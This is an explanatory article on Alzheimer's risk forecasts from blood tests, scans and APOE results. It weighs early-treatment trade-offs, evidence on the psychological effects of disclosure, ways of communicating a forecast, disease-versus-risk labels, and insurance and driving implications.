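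The trials in people with symptoms provide some support for treating early. In the donanemab trial, people with low or medium tau who took the drug declined 35% less on the main outcome than those on placebo, compared with 22% less when the analysis included people with high tau. But these percentages depend on how fast the placebo group declined. On the CDR Sum of Boxes, the drug reduced decline by 0.67 points in people with low or medium tau and by 0.70 points when people with high tau were included, so the absolute benefit was no larger in people at an earlier stage. Supporters of early treatment can reply that 76 weeks is too short for a slower decline to make a large difference.

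Critics of early treatment point out that some people with abnormal markers never decline, so they would take the drug's risks with no decline to prevent. Based on lifetime risks from the Mayo Clinic study, this would be true of roughly a quarter of women and more than a third of men, even among 65-year-olds with high amyloid and APOE ε4. The share would be higher in people without APOE ε4.

The p-tau217 study gives an idea of the trade-off over a shorter period. Of 100 unimpaired people with very high levels, 38 would develop impairment within five years. If a drug lowered the rate by 30%, about 28 would, so treating all 100 would prevent or delay impairment in about ten. If side effects were as common as in the main donanemab trial, 24 would have brain swelling, six of them with symptoms. The slower dosing schedule would reduce these numbers to about 16 and three.

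If the forecast was wrong and the group's true risk was 24%, treatment would help only six or seven people, with the same number harmed. Side effects might be less common before symptoms, because people with less amyloid have a lower risk of swelling. The 30% is also an assumption, and TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 should provide the first good estimate of it for donanemab.

Even a good result would not show how long the delay lasts. A five-year count would look much the same whether ten people each gained six months or eight years. If the benefit is short, a healthy 60-year-old has good reason to wait for symptoms or a higher risk before accepting the chance of brain swelling. If it lasts, waiting could do more harm than the side effects.

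## What should people be told about their own forecast?

A healthy person can now learn their risk of Alzheimer's disease from a gene test, a brain scan or a blood sample. Doctors long worried that the news would do serious psychological harm. More than 20 years ago, researchers began testing whether it does, starting with results for the *APOE* gene.

### Learning about a risk gene

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports the first trial of a programme called REVEAL. Between 2000 and 2003, the trial randomly assigned 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease to learn their *APOE* type (111 people) or not (51). Both groups saw charts of how risk rises with age and family history, so the trial measured only the extra effect of learning the gene result.

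Over the following year, average anxiety was 4.5 on a 63-point scale among those who learned their type and 4.4 among those who didn't. Depression scores were 8.8 and 8.7 out of 60. The Impact of Event Scale measured distress about the test by asking about intrusive thoughts and avoidance. Its average was 6.9 out of 75 among those who learned their type and 7.5 among those who didn't. Of those who learned their type, people with the risk variant ε4 averaged 8.5 and those without it averaged 4.8. Green and colleagues treat a score of 20 to 40 as a possible sign of significant distress.

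The people in the trial were unusually ready for the news. The researchers interviewed 301 people by phone, but 130 dropped out before randomisation, most of them before giving blood. The researchers excluded another nine, seven for low cognitive scores and two for high depression scores. Those who stayed averaged nearly 17 years of education, and only three of the people who learned their genotype had two copies of ε4. Anxiety and depression before the test strongly predicted anxiety and depression afterwards, so the trial provides the least reassurance about people who are already anxious or depressed.

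Later REVEAL trials tested cheaper ways to deliver the result. One of them, *A randomized noninferiority trial of condensed protocols for genetic risk disclosure of Alzheimer's disease*, compared standard counselling with shorter sessions in 343 adults. According to a summary in *CONNECT4 APOE* by Wood, Langbaum and colleagues (2026), a brief brochure did no worse than extensive counselling, provided a genetic counsellor took the sample and explained the result. But *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* notes that the second and third REVEAL trials excluded anyone with two or more affected parents or siblings, a group with particular reason to want a test.

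People with two copies of ε4 seem to find the news more distressing. Neurology Reviews' *Learning Genetic Risk for Alzheimer’s Disease May Not Cause Long-Term Distress* (2013) describes an analysis of three trials in which their distress about the test rose for about six months and then fell.

Wood and colleagues' own trial included 130 such people among its 598 participants, all aged 60 to 75 and screened for depression and anxiety. It found little difference between telephone and video disclosure. Its results also suggest that many people who ask for a test may already be more pessimistic than they need to be. Before learning their result, participants put their chance of developing Alzheimer's disease at 47% on average. Within a week of the result, the average had fallen to about 32%, although 73% of them had just learned that they carried at least one copy of ε4. Six months later it had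 risen to about 37%.

### Learning about amyloid and p-tau217

An abnormal scan might be more upsetting than a risk gene, because it shows that something has already changed in the brain. The largest study of this, *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3,414 volunteers for AHEAD 3-45, the lecanemab trial in people without symptoms. The volunteers learned their amyloid and *APOE* results at the same visit, after being taught what the results could mean. Staff telephoned them one to three days later to measure their distress on the same 75-point scale.

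| Amyloid on the scan | No copies of ε4 | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Intermediate | 4.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| Elevated | 8.7 | 10.4 | 14.1 |

Grill and colleagues point out that no group's average reached a level of clinical concern, but averages can hide a distressed minority. In the group with elevated amyloid and two copies of ε4, the standard deviation was 12.4 points. If scores followed a typical skewed distribution, about a quarter of that group would have scored above 20, compared with about one in 20 of those with neither risk. *New Alzheimer’s disease diagnostics and psychological clinical perspectives* reports the same pattern in disclosure research generally: average anxiety and depression barely change, but a minority of people suffer anxiety, depressive symptoms or a lasting sense of stigma.

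The AHEAD volunteers also had something to gain from bad news, because elevated amyloid made them eligible for a drug trial. Someone who gets the same result from a private laboratory is not offered a trial.

The study that came closest to disclosing an actual forecast is a randomised trial, *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers* (Hartz, Jackson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered 341 unimpaired people, aged 65 or over, their research results and an estimate of their risk of symptomatic Alzheimer's disease within five years. Fewer than half went on to receive them in the trial, which compared 70 people who got their results within weeks with 66 who waited a year.

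Among people with elevated amyloid, depression scores rose by 0.7 points more in those who got their results early (95% interval 0.0 to 1.3). This difference is far below the 4-point change that the researchers considered clinically significant, but it is weak support for the title's claim of no psychological impact because the interval only just reaches zero. The data are compatible with a small average rise in low mood but not with serious average harm.

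Many people would rather not know their own forecast. In *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*, Goswami, Hartz and colleagues (2025) report that 40% of 274 research participants declined to learn their results. Black participants and people who had a parent with Alzheimer's dementia were more likely to decline, and the most common reason was that knowing would be a burden. Disclosure studies therefore measure the reactions of people who wanted their results.

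There is much less evidence on p-tau217. At a clinic in Monza, Italy, people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment learned their p-tau217 result along with other risk information. *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline* reports a median distress score of 11.5 among those with a positive result, on a revised version of the scale, where 33 suggests post-traumatic stress. Their scores differed from those of people with a negative result, but not after adjustment for age and *APOE* type. However, the sample was small. *Returning pTau‐217 results* (Erickson, Harkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods of eSMARTER, a trial that should provide better evidence.

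The initial distress of learning an amyloid result usually fades. In interviews for *Long-term impact of disclosing amyloid PET results to individuals with subjective cognitive decline*, people with elevated amyloid recalled disappointment and dread, which often eased over the following years as they noticed no rapid deterioration. *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results* also found little lasting distress, and some of its participants no longer remembered their result correctly.

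### Does knowing change memory or behaviour?

A forecast could affect the test scores used to check it. *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance* (2014) found that older adults who knew they carried ε4 rated their own memory lower and did worse on verbal memory tests than carriers who didn't know. Worry may distract people during a test, or they may give up sooner because they expect to fail.

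The effect of knowing one's APOE genotype on test performance seems to depend on the circumstances of the test. In *Task Order Moderates the Effects of APOE Genotype Awareness on Digit Span Performance*, Menon, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) studied 196 older adults and found that the effect on their ability to repeat strings of digits depended on the order of the tests.

Hartz and colleagues' trial suggests that any lasting effect is small. Among people with elevated amyloid, the change in a combined cognitive score was 0.10 points worse in those who knew their result, with an interval from 0.25 points worse to 0.06 better. The researchers had set 0.26 points as the limit for a meaningful decline, so the interval only just excluded one. Even a small effect could matter for someone near a diagnostic cut-off. If knowing her result lowers a woman's score on a memory test by one point, a clinic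 may record MCI a year early, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

Learning a result can also change behaviour, and a reassuring one may make people less motivated to adopt healthier habits. *Dementia risk communication. A user manual for Brain Health Services* (Visser, Minguillon and colleagues, 2021) summarises a REVEAL analysis in which people who learned that they carried ε4 were more likely than non-carriers to report a year later that they had changed their habits to protect against Alzheimer's disease. But *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants at high dementia risk* found that motivation to make such changes fell after an amyloid scan, most of all in people whose amyloid was not elevated. A doctor who gives someone a good result should also tell them that they can still develop dementia from strokes or another brain disease.

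### A date, a range or a number out of 100

At 72, Anna, the imagined patient, could have had a blood test from which a p-tau217 clock predicted symptoms at 78. With a median error of 3.5 years, half of all such forecasts miss by more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve, the same forecast can take three forms:

| Form | What Anna would hear |
|---|---|
| Date | "Your symptoms will start at 78." |
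| Range | "If you develop symptoms, there is an 80% chance that they will start between 74 and 85." |
| Frequency | "Of 100 people like you, about 34 will have symptoms within five years." |

The date is the easiest part of a forecast to remember and the most misleading, because it leaves out the margin of error and the possibility that symptoms never come. NIH's *Blood test predicts start of Alzheimer’s disease symptoms* (2026) gives the clocks' margin of error, but it also says that a person whose p-tau217 is elevated at 60 "would develop symptoms about 20 years later", as if symptoms were certain. That figure is a median from one of the study's two models, and the other model's estimate was 14 years.

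A range shows how little is known about the timing, which helps someone deciding when to retire. It can still mislead people if they assume symptoms will start at the earliest date, or count on staying well until the latest. An 80% range should be wrong for one person in five. Anna's symptoms, for example, began at 73, a year before the start of her range.

The frequency suits decisions with a deadline, such as whether to join a five-year trial, and it also shows how many people stay well. But its accuracy depends on the model. The figure of 34 in 100 is based on the assumption that everyone eventually develops symptoms. The study's other model implied a later average onset for Anna, at age 84. With that average and the same spread, only about 8 in 100 would have symptoms within five years.

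Visser and colleagues recommend telling people their absolute risk over a stated period and showing it in a picture. They suggest describing a 35% risk as the chance of drawing a red marble from a bag of 100 in which 35 are red. Most of the evidence for this advice comes from cancer care, and they call for studies that compare ways of explaining dementia risk. It is still uncertain whether patients and relatives would best understand a range, a frequency or a date.

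Relative risks are especially easy to misread. In the July 2026 p-tau217 study, each standard-deviation increase in p-tau217 was associated with a 38% higher rate of progression, and people with very high levels had a 38% risk of impairment within five years. The two figures match by coincidence, but a patient could easily mistake the first for the second. For people just above the average level, the Alzheimer's Association gives a five-year risk of 15%. A doctor can say that, of 100 such people, 15 developed impairment within five years and 85 did not.

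"Impairment" also needs explaining, because the study counted both MCI and dementia as impairment. Visser and colleagues note that many members of the public use "Alzheimer's disease" and "dementia" interchangeably. Someone who hears "a 38% risk of Alzheimer's" may imagine needing full-time care within five years.

People usually want to know more than which category they are in. *Amyloid‐PET disclosure in Subjective Cognitive Decline* followed 57 people with memory complaints, 15 of whom had amyloid. Six months after the scan, 45% of those with amyloid wanted more information, compared with 12% of the others. They asked about drug research and how to slow the disease.

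People who already have MCI have more reason to be given a personal estimate of their risk, because that risk is higher and treatment may be available. Yet Visser and colleagues report that few clinicians give them one, and that some can offer only "fifty-fifty". *Development and Usability of ADappt* describes a web tool that calculates an MCI patient's risk of dementia from MRI and spinal fluid results and shows it as a picture. But Visser and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which learning an amyloid result did not help people with MCI understand their diagnosis or cope with its uncertainty.

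### Is it a disease or a risk?

Doctors also have to decide what to call a positive result in someone who feels well. The Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria allow a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease based on abnormal markers alone. Criteria published the same year by the International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists, classify most such people as at risk of the disease rather than as having it. The group makes exceptions for a few groups of people who are almost certain to develop symptoms, such as carriers of dominant mutations.

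Supporters of the Alzheimer's Association approach argue that a disease is a process in the body, whether or not the patient has noticed it. Doctors diagnose cancer from a screening scan and diabetes from a blood sample without waiting for symptoms. A definition based on symptoms also groups together people with different brain diseases, which makes it harder to test a drug aimed at one of them.

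The Working Group's main objection is that many people with positive markers will never become ill, which the Mayo Clinic's lifetime estimates support. Telling everyone with positive markers that they have Alzheimer's disease could cause fear and stigma, with no treatment to offer them. Some specialists compare a high p-tau217 level to high cholesterol, which doctors call a risk factor for heart disease.

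The comparison with cholesterol is open to challenge because cholesterol in the blood damages arteries, whereas p-tau217 is a sign of plaques already in the brain. A closer match might be a narrowed artery that causes no pain, which doctors do call heart disease. The two sides mostly agree about the biology but disagree about how likely harm must be before a doctor uses the name of a feared illness.

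A clinician following the Alzheimer's Association criteria could say: "You have Alzheimer's disease at its first stage. You have no symptoms, and you may never have any." One following the Working Group could say, "You don't have Alzheimer's disease, but this result puts you at higher risk of it." Without using either label, the AHEAD investigators told people with elevated amyloid that they had plaques in the brain, that this raised their risk of cognitive impairment and dementia, and that it did not mean they would definitely develop Alzheimer's dementia. Adding a five-year risk to that wording would give patients most of what they need, whichever definition is adopted.

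### Should people without symptoms take the test?

Both sides currently advise against testing people without symptoms in ordinary care. Grill and colleagues first want trials to show that a safe treatment can delay impairment. The NIH summary of March 2026 says the p-tau217 test is not recommended for cognitively normal people and that the clocks are not yet accurate enough for individual use.

Petersen and colleagues ask people not to use their models to find a personal date of onset, but anyone can open the web tool that calculates one. Ballard (2026), in *Blood test “clocks” predict when Alzheimer’s symptoms will start*, describes the tool as a way for researchers to explore the models. A worried person with a laboratory report will probably not see the difference between exploring a model and getting a personal forecast. A warning beside the result, and a range instead of a single age,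 would caution that person more effectively than a sentence in a journal article.

People without symptoms are already taking blood tests for Alzheimer's. *Blood tests to predict Alzheimer’s are causing confusion and distress* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that some buy the tests from consumer laboratory services and others persuade a doctor to order them. The two tests that US regulators have authorised are meant to help diagnose people who already have cognitive symptoms. Jeff Williamson, a geriatrician at Wake Forest, had seen two to three dozen cognitively normal patients with test results in 18 months, most of them in their fifties and sixties. Some had begun to see every lost key or forgotten name as a sign of the disease.

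Some of these results are wrong. A neurologist in the same article says he sees false positives every week, and he blames one on a sample that probably thawed over a holiday weekend. Kidney disease and muscle breakdown can also distort the result. Rachel Buckley, who led the July 2026 study, has much less confidence in the test when levels are moderate than when they are very low or very high.

The reassuring disclosure studies don't show that buying a test is safe, because a customer may get the result by email. Study participants received an explanation of the possible results beforehand and heard their own result from a trained person. Many studies also screened for depression or anxiety, and the one reported in *Cognitively unimpaired adults’ reactions to disclosure of amyloid PET scan results* required participants to complete a comprehension check.

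Patients whose doctors order the test can have the same experience. *Study Design of the Evaluation of Self‐Mediated Alternatives for Risk Testing Education* (Langlois, Bradbury and colleagues, 2025) notes that US law requires the immediate release of most medical test results, and that genetic counsellors and dementia specialists are already in short supply. The simplest remedy is to have the conversation before the blood draw, when the person can still decline the test.

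There is also a case against too much caution. Visser and colleagues argue that people have a right to know their risk as well as a right not to know it, and that knowing can help them plan or look after their health. One 70-year-old in the New York Times article responded to a high result by exercising more and checking that her will and medical power of attorney were up to date. She acknowledged that she could have done all of this without a test, but she did it only after getting her result.

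### Insurance, work and driving

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) stops US health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and bars employers with 15 or more workers from using it in decisions such as hiring and firing. The law does not apply to life insurance, disability insurance or long-term care insurance, which is the policy someone expecting dementia is most likely to want.

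GINA protects an *APOE* result but probably not a p-tau217 result. Under GINA, a protein test is genetic only if it detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, and p-tau217 measures a disease process. The Affordable Care Act still prevents most health insurers from charging more for an existing condition, and the Americans with Disabilities Act limits the medical questions that employers can ask. It is less clear whether the disability law would protect a worker with an abnormal marker and no symptoms. Jalayne Arias, a health policy researcher quoted in the New York Times article, warns of discrimination by life and long-term care insurers, retirement communities and even employers.

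Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 goes further on genes, making it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract, including life insurance. But the act defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA or chromosomes. A Canadian can therefore keep an *APOE* result from a life insurer but may still have to disclose the result of a p-tau217 test, which measures a protein.

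The dispute over words could have practical consequences. When asked on an application whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with Alzheimer's disease, a healthy person with a positive blood test might have to answer yes under one set of criteria and no under the other.

Driving should be simpler, because an abnormal marker doesn't impair driving. US states set their own rules, and California requires doctors to report Alzheimer's disease and related disorders that are severe enough that they are likely to affect driving. A person with normal cognition shouldn't meet that description, although the word "Alzheimer's" in a medical record might still prompt questions.

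Research results don't necessarily stay private. WashU Medicine says its investigators don't add them to medical records, but a result can end up there if the participant shares it with a doctor. Before giving blood, anyone considering a test should find out what insurers can ask, because a person who has learned their result can't truthfully deny knowing it.
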